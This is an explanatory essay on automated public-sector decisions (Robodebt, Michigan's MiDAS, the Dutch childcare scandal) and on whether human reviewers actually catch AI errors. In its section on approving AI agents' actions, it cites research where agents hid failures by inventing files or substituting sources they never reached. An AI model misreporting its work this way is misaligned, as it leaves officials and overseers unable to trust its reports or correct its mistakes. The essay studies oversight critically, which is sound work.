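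Officers had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year before Australia's Robodebt software began generating about 20,000 letters a week. If people didn't respond, the department could send debt collectors and take their tax refunds, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025.

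The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept running it for three more years. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared one debt based on averaged income unlawful, and that month the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

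An officer checking cases the old way would have prevented many of these debts. The casual worker's payslips, for example, would have shown that she earned nothing in the fortnights for which she claimed. But the department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, which would have taken 39 years at the old pace. A law requiring a proper investigation of each case would therefore have prevented these debts mainly by making a scheme of this size impossible. Huq thought this kind of friction might justify human involvement in some uses of state power.

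An officer who only checked the software's arithmetic would have changed very little, because the arithmetic was correct (26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000). Meers and colleagues reported that the Ombudsman's investigators were satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. Later versions of the scheme gave staff a larger role, according to BTW Media, but the department kept raising debts based on averaged income.

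*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the commission's summary of its findings, concludes that the averaging rule itself, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. Officials at the Department of Social Services had raised the need for a change in the law in January and February 2015, before the scheme began. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose how the department would use averaging. The people overseeing Robodebt therefore had the information to stop it before it raised any debts.

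Carney adds that the scheme reversed the burden of proof. The department had no evidence of what the casual worker earned in any given fortnight, but she owed the money unless she could disprove the debt. If Parliament had authorised averaging, her debt of A$5,200 would have been lawful but no more accurate, and she would still have had to disprove it. Carney doubts that, without a change of government, the oversight of the time would have ended a scheme that was lawful but otherwise identical to Robodebt.

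Some people had won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal by February 2017, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept pursuing the rest. Carney accuses the government of gaming the tribunal system to avoid accountability. The royal commission later recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-instance rulings on social security, which would have let other people with averaged debts learn that someone had already successfully challenged a debt like theirs.

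### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could flag a suspicious record, make a finding of fraud and impose a penalty without human involvement. GovTech reports that it reviewed cases from as far back as 2007.

One of the agency's methods resembled Robodebt's. Michigan employers reported wages for each quarter, and the agency averaged them over the quarter's 13 weeks. A man who earned $6,000 in six weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of his claim. The agency took this as a sign that he had been working and hiding it.

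MiDAS replaced the adjudicators who had decided whether claimants committed fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal service for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that this could in itself be a good thing, since computers are cheaper and more consistent. He objected that the system flagged claimants too broadly, including innocent people. Fraud also requires intent. A computer can find an overpayment by comparing two records, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the claimant lied or misunderstood a form.

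The state eventually re-examined the findings of fraud that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the computer decided alone and cases it referred to an investigator:

| Who made the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
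|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite comes from an earlier, partial review. In that review, the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The later figure of 85% covers many more cases, so it is the better one to compare with the 44%.

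Both rates are rarely available for the same agency, period and type of decision, but they aren't enough to work out how many errors the investigators caught. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the table leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose that 85% of the accusations investigators received were false, as in the cases the computer decided alone, and that they never cleared a guilty person. Out of 1,000 accusations, 850 would be false and 150 true. For 44% of the remaining findings to be false, the investigators would have had to dismiss about 730 of the 850 false accusations, or 86%. But if only 44% of the accusations the computer referred were false, investigators could have confirmed every one and produced the same figure. They could therefore have caught most of the false accusations or none, though the size of the gap between the two rates makes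 it likely that they caught some.

There is better evidence on why the investigators' cases went wrong. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, reports that it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Staff had looked at the files, but they followed the same bad rule as the computer. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which a reviewer could have done before accusing anyone.

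A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency concluded that most people in the full review had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some reversals reflect a lack of proof. This was still a serious failure, because the agency had labelled people fraudsters without sufficient evidence.

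The reviewed and appealed cases involved 49,910 people. The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who lost their benefits. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Victims also won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

Reviewing decisions afterwards did little to limit the damage, because people appealed only 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total. One reason may be that they did not know about the findings in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014. In an earlier review, only 8% of appeals had upheld the accusation of fraud, so the few people who did appeal had a very good chance of winning.

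In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases, and only trained staff may now decide them. A person who asked each claimant for an explanation before judging intent would probably have prevented a large share of the harm. But the agency also needed to stop averaging wages and to tell people they had been accused. It kept MiDAS itself and was still designing a replacement in December 2023 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

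### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay part of the bill themselves. The authority used risk profiles to help select people to investigate. If it found a mistake, such as an incorrectly completed form or too small a contribution, it could stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had paid. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and underpaid her own share by 300 might have to repay all of it. According to NL Times (2020), the authority treated such parents as fraudsters from 2012 and regarded dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. It did not tell them why it had stopped the benefit.

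In the Dutch childcare fraud cases, a risk profile could bring a family to an official's attention, but officials pursued the parents and judges heard their appeals. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported from the first parliamentary inquiry that ministers, civil servants, members of parliament and judges all had a part in what happened. No one had removed a human step comparable to the ones removed in Australia and Michigan.

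The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, and many had to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple who had to repay 1,500 euros a month, more than the wife earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised the debt from 30,000 euros to 170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The article also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. That number doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts, but it gives some idea of the harm that winning an appeal years later cannot undo.

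In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court for benefits cases abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law it had previously upheld. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and justice"; 2024, English summary), the report of a second inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed all three branches of government. It found that parliament had passed flawed laws that treated mistakes as fraud, agencies had acted unlawfully, and administrative courts had ignored devastating results they knew about.

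The inquiry also found that agencies had a financial reason to be harsh, because they justified enforcement with "business cases" based on the money they expected to recover. Requiring an official to confirm each demand is a weak safeguard when the agency relies on the money those demands bring in.

Adding another official to approve each repayment would therefore have achieved little, unless that official could reclaim 300 euros instead of 10,000. Changing the law so that the authority could reclaim only what a parent owed would have achieved much more, because even software acting alone would then have billed her 300 euros. That change would not have ended the discrimination, because the risk profiles would still have directed investigators towards some groups more than others. The inquiry concluded that this use of data violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment.

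The inquiry recommended giving people a right to personal contact with the government, providing more legal aid, and testing new laws against the constitution. It also called on parliament to abolish the benefits system, and warned that without changes the same thing could happen again.

The compensation scheme has since erred in the opposite direction, paying about 20,000 parents who were not entitled to the money, according to sources cited by NL Times (2026). Officials had assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. The state had earlier made parents prove their innocence, and now it struggled to check their claims at all. Most people would prefer this error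 to the earlier one, but it shows that moving the burden of proof changes who is harmed by mistakes without eliminating them.

### Australia's planned framework

In its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated public services, with a clear way for people to seek review, and to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also said departments should explain on their websites how they use automation, and release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message differently, as "There should have been a human in the loop".

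These measures fit what went wrong in Robodebt fairly well. An outside expert who read the averaging rule in 2016 could have seen, without reviewing any individual cases, that it would produce false debts for casual workers. The commission also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems.

In 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. On automation, it agreed to *consider* a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. On 20 July 2026, three years after the commission reported, ministers announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. The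 announcement, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, contains no draft rules or deadline.

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said the aim was that "there's always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making", according to Ikonomou's *Public service to get AI guardrails for fairer system*. This could mean that a person decides each case, or that a manager answers for the system as a whole. Robodebt had many people in its chain in the second sense, including the officials who designed it and the ministers who defended it.

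Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It had not passed when OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarised it. The bill would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgments, and would require a risk assessment before they automate other significant actions. People would get notice and an explanation, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could review and audit systems. High-risk uses would require a human on the loop, meaning someone who can override the software.

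The ban on automating discretion would probably not have caught Robodebt, because dividing annual income by the number of fortnights involves no discretion. The bill also forbids unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful and ran for years. The risk assessment and a planned public register of systems would have been more useful, provided that the register's entries disclosed the averaging rule. Carney complains that under the reforms made so far, the workings of a similar scheme could still be secret. He thinks Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has neglected harm caused by the design of a whole system.

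Australia is expanding automated enforcement again before any framework exists to govern it. Some of the most severe penalties under the "targeted compliance framework", which punishes benefit recipients who don't meet their obligations, were due to resume in the last week of October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of a faulty computer system and failures to apply social security policy correctly. The employment department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training, but advocates cited in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

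## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In experiments, people who review an AI system's decisions usually correct some of its mistakes but also change some of its right answers to wrong ones. Whether the decisions improve overall depends largely on whether the people or the system were better at the task to begin with. There is less evidence from real workplaces, and two well-known cases are discouraging. Reviewers at Polish job centres and an American health insurer approved nearly all of the systems' decisions.

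### Measuring a reviewer

A caseworker's catch rate (the share of the software's wrong decisions she corrects) means little without her false override rate (the share of its right decisions she changes), and vice versa. A caseworker who approves every decision the software makes has a rate of zero on both measures. One who reverses every refusal catches all the wrongful refusals but also reverses all the correct ones.

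Agencies rarely know either rate, because they would first have to know which decisions were wrong. Usually they can count only how often reviewers disagreed with the software, so they can't tell whether the changes were corrections or new errors. Researchers avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, and sometimes plant the errors themselves.

Some experiments report only how accurate people were with and without the software, but readers can still use those figures to work out the minimum share of the software's mistakes that people caught. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people identified birds in pictures. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people using the AI 90%. Out of every 100 pictures, the AI got 27 wrong and people using it got 10 wrong, so they must have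 corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes, or about 63%.

In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, while people alone were right 55% of the time. People using the AI reached 69%, four points lower than if they had accepted all its answers. For every 100 reviews, they must have replaced at least four of the AI's right answers with wrong ones, plus one more for each AI error they corrected.

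### When a person improves on the software

The birds and the hotel reviews fit a wider pattern. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The combination beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone.

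When people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the system, while people who are worse than the system don't. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what a human-in-the-loop rule requires.

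The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when granting or refusing a claim. For creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the average was a gain of 0.19, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. A newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier one. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

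These averages cover very different tasks and count all errors equally, but they still undermine the assumption that adding a person can only help. If housing software becomes more accurate than caseworkers, having caseworkers review every decision will probably produce more errors than using the software alone, even if it produces fewer than caseworkers deciding alone.

### Doctors with AI advice

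Doctors can improve on poor AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The cases were deliberately complex, and five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. If the doctors had always followed the AI's single recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time. Doctors without AI did so 47.1% of the time, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

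The doctors often adjusted the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it. When it was poor, they tended to pick a treatment one step away from the recommended one, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. A caseworker who can only approve or reject a refusal cannot adjust it in this way. But the doctors also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided doctors did, whether or not it was good.

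Where the AI is better than the doctors, adding a doctor has not improved on the AI's own results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians written cases based on real patients. Those with the usual reference tools scored 75% for diagnostic reasoning, those who consulted the AI after answering scored 82%, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract, which was not significantly higher than the scores of the clinicians who used it.

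A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving physicians a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

| Trial | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
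| Sivaraman and colleagues, complex sepsis cases | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% with a single recommendation |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 16 points above doctors alone | 76% |

The sepsis figures count optimal choices and the other two trials used a marking scheme, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

Overall scores don't show what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested this with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half of them could consult ordinary ChatGPT answers on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six answers. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. Consulting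 ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The second group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. Even doctors trained to be sceptical, with over 12 minutes for each case, would then have missed more than a third of the diagnoses when the advice was wrong.

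An older study of mammograms roughly measures how often reviewers correct wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones. In that study, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 ratings wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 45.5% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, but inexperienced ones for only 19.8%. When the suggestion was right, the very experienced radiologists still gave a different rating about 18% of the time, and the inexperienced ones about 20%.

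At these rates, a very experienced radiologist reading those 40 mammograms would fix five or six errors and introduce about five. An inexperienced one would fix two and introduce nearly six. With an AI that was wrong this often, requiring a radiologist to check its work would therefore add almost no accuracy if the radiologist was very experienced, and would reduce accuracy if the radiologist was inexperienced.

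### Discrimination that no single case reveals

Discrimination may be visible only across many decisions, unlike a misdiagnosis, which a doctor can recognise from one patient's file. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct it. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

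Some of the professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and gave men and Germans higher grades. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

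The professionals often disagreed with the systems. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by always following either system. Their frequent disagreement with the generic system did not remove its bias, so an agency cannot take frequent overrides as proof that its reviewers prevent discrimination.

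In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third group, which included many people with disabilities, chronic illness or addictions. In practice, the centres could offer this group little. Clerks could reject the computer's result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

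Nobody knows how many of the results were wrong, but the override rate limits how many errors the clerks could have corrected. If the computer put one person in ten in the wrong group, clerks who changed under 1% of the results corrected fewer than a tenth of the mistakes. Clerks may also have influenced the results beforehand, because they matched people's answers to fixed options, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A sympathetic clerk could have chosen an option that led to a better group without it counting as an override.

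Clerks rarely overrode the system, even though 44% of job centres said in an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mainly to a lack of time, along with fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court found that parliament should have set out in law what data the system used.

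### Batches of refusals at Cigna

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals even faster. A computer checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

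Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors used this method to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. A reviewer who spends a second on a claim and sees no medical record has almost no chance of noticing that the treatment was necessary, so the doctors must have caught almost none of the machine's mistakes.

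Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor read the file and overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such refusals.

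Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no patient was denied care. A patient who cannot afford a surprise bill may still avoid the next test.

### Why reviewers approve so much

Automation bias is part of why reviewers miss a machine's mistakes, but accepting its answer is often sensible. Suppose the housing software gets 2% of claims wrong, a caseworker deciding alone would get 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims, she would correctly disagree with 19 of the software's 20 errors, but she would also disagree with 49 of its 980 right decisions, so she would be right in only 28% of their disagreements.

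If she acted on every disagreement, she would correct 19 mistakes but introduce 49, adding 30 errors overall. Always deferring to the software would leave those 19 mistakes in place. To do better than the software, she needs some way to tell the 19 cases from the other 49, such as a payslip that the software did not have.

Reviewers often have no such information. A caseworker who sees only the tax record will find the same 2,700 the software found and confirm the refusal. Similarly, Michigan's investigators followed the same wage-averaging rule as the fraud software they were supposed to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

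An explanation from the system may not help reviewers catch its mistakes, because the explanation and the mistake come from the same source. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations in general made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

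Errors are rare in most real systems. If one file in 50 is wrong, a caseworker may spend a whole morning approving correct decisions and get bored, because careful reading turns up no errors. Trials in which a third or half of the advice is wrong do not recreate this boredom, so they may overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared for the cases it cannot handle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this also applies to people who supervise AI.

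Managers can make careful review even harder. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared. Its dashboards allowed four minutes for each request to approve treatment in advance, and doctors complained that this was too short to do the job well, according to an article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

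In Poland, it took clerks more effort to change the software's result than to approve it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software recorded every change a clerk made, and the clerk was supposed to type a justification. Approving the result involved neither step, which gave busy clerks a good reason to agree.

### Can a weak check do harm?

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that requiring human review can do harm if reviewers don't catch mistakes. In passages quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he objects that policies on human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies still reassure the public, and so "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

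This argument depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. A promise of human review makes things worse if it leads officials to approve a flawed system they would otherwise have rejected. If they would have used the system anyway, a weak reviewer may still catch some mistakes. Cigna's case fits Green's description in one respect, because many states required a doctor to review medical refusals and the company's legal department accepted a process in which the doctor only signed them. But without that requirement, Cigna could have refused the same claims with no doctor. The requirement did more harm only if regulators or patients trusted the refusals more because a doctor had signed them.

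Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that combining a person with a machine can create problems that neither had alone. A caseworker may apply consistent software inconsistently, for example, or stop using her own judgment because the software seems reliable. Policymakers overlook these problems when they assume that the combined system will have both a person's flexibility and a machine's consistency. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their warning. Professionals who used the fair system kept their own preference for Germans, while those who used the generic one adopted its bias towards men.

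### Does better design solve the problem?

Defenders of human review can reply that these findings show only that badly designed review fails. A doctor can't reasonably be expected to catch errors in 1.2 seconds, and the Polish clerks might have changed more results if they had not feared their supervisors. This is plausible, but if it is right, reviewers should perform better with training, more time or a better interface, and the trials only partly support that prediction.

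Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect the 44 physicians in Pakistan from faulty advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Warnings work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI advice from a newer ChatGPT model on six cases, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model was on standard tests, and a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating for each answer. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

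However, the researchers set the warning light by averaging ratings from three other AI models. The improvement therefore shows that people can use a good warning, but not that they would have found the errors without one. If all the models made the same error, the light might be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor could trust that answer more than they would have without the light.

Giving doctors less directive advice doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues also tested two less directive kinds of advice, expecting them to leave doctors more room to reason. Doctors who saw two or three options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time, and those who saw a list of options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. Both groups did worse than doctors who saw a single recommendation, although the difference was statistically significant only for the second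 group. Some doctors found conflicting options frustrating, and others said a single recommendation had made them think again about the patient.

Another popular remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which should stop them from anchoring on it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to overall scores, and clinicians who used the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the transcripts, the AI also appeared to take clinicians' answers into account when they answered first, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. If so, the clinician and the AI were not giving two separate opinions.

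The evidence on review time is indirect. Clinicians in that trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and still did not outperform the AI. *AI Consilium* describes another trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it but took longer, and again did not automatically do better than the model alone. A reviewer with ten minutes could find things that one with twenty seconds will miss, but extra time helps only if there is something to find and the reviewer can recognise it.

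Dividing the work between a person and the software looks more promising than having the person repeat it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For the housing claim, a caseworker could establish whether 2,700 was one month's pay, and the software could do the arithmetic. The finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The earlier meta-analysis found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

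The reply is partly right, because some changes do help reviewers. But none of these trials shows that a well-designed review will reliably improve on a system that is already better than the reviewer. A legislature that relies on the reply would need evidence about the particular task, reviewers and software involved.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in a single case, which makes it much harder to review. Suppose an agent needs 30 steps to process a housing claim and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all 30 steps are right is

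0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If each claim takes 30 steps and each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, about one claim in four would contain a mistake. But an official who had to approve every step would go through 30,000 steps for every 1,000 claims, and only about one step in 100 would be faulty.

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. People can't realistically read everything instead, because agents produce plans, reasoning, tool commands and messages to other agents faster than a person can follow. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

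Reading only the agent's final report is risky too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. An official who reads that a claimant's bank records show undeclared income may be unable to tell that the agent never opened the records.

They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents lose the skills and awareness that supervision requires. This could become a vicious circle. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later mistakes harder to notice. They present this circle as a possibility, in a position paper with no new experiment. Their evidence on declining skills comes from various uses of AI, including essay writing,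 so it is uncertain how quickly a benefits official would lose the ability to judge a claim.

The paper's proposals would replace constant approvals with fewer, more careful ones. An organisation could let an agent take minor actions without approval, have software check whatever needs no judgment, and ask a person to approve only consequential steps or a complete batch of related work. For the housing claim, that might mean a single approval just before a refusal. The official would have more time for it, but a mistake from step three might already have affected everything in the file. She could catch the mistake only if she could see the original payslips and bank records as well as the agent's account of them.

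Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice. For example, an agency could slip 50 wrongful refusals into its officials' work and withdraw them before they reached applicants. If the officials approved 45 of them, the agency could estimate that they were catching about one error in ten.

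## What does a required human cost in time, money and lives?

Requiring a person to decide every case has drawbacks even when that person does the job well. An agency has to pay someone to read the files, and claimants have to wait their turn. On the roads and in medicine, the rule may also lead to deaths if it blocks software that is safer than the people it would replace, or that reaches patients no doctor would have seen. Several public services report large gains from automation, but their figures often cover only one step of the process, and much of the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the result.

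### Faster decisions in Sweden and Canada

Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 40,000 people, was the first municipality in the country to fully automate decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation*. Its software checks applications for social assistance, a benefit for people with too little to live on, against other public records. Handling times fell from ten days to one, according to an account published by the OECD and apparently written by the municipality. UiPath, which sold the town its software, says the earlier wait was eight days.

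It is unclear how much of this gain came from removing the caseworker. Schlyter (2018), a manager in the town's welfare department, presented a chart that appears to show that software did 63% to 79% of the calculations each month but made only 26% to 37% of the decisions and payments. If so, caseworkers made about two-thirds of the decisions. Yet the municipality reports that every applicant got an answer within 24 hours. If both accounts describe the same period, most applicants got their quick answer from a caseworker. Automatic calculation and a reorganised office may have saved more time than full automation did.

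Schlyter's slides also show that spending on the benefit fell by 11% between 2016 and 2017, while more people left it for work or study. Without a comparison town, nobody can tell whether automation caused either change. Lower spending is an improvement only if the town did not refuse people who qualified.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) reports that software helps it assess some visa applications faster, while officers still make the final decisions. It has used the software to sort temporary visa applications since 2018. IRCC's 2022 briefing, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, states that the department can assess the eligibility of simple cases 87% faster with it. The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, it can approve an applicant's eligibility,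 but an officer then checks whether there is some other reason to keep the person out and makes the final decision. A ban on fully automated decisions would still allow this arrangement.

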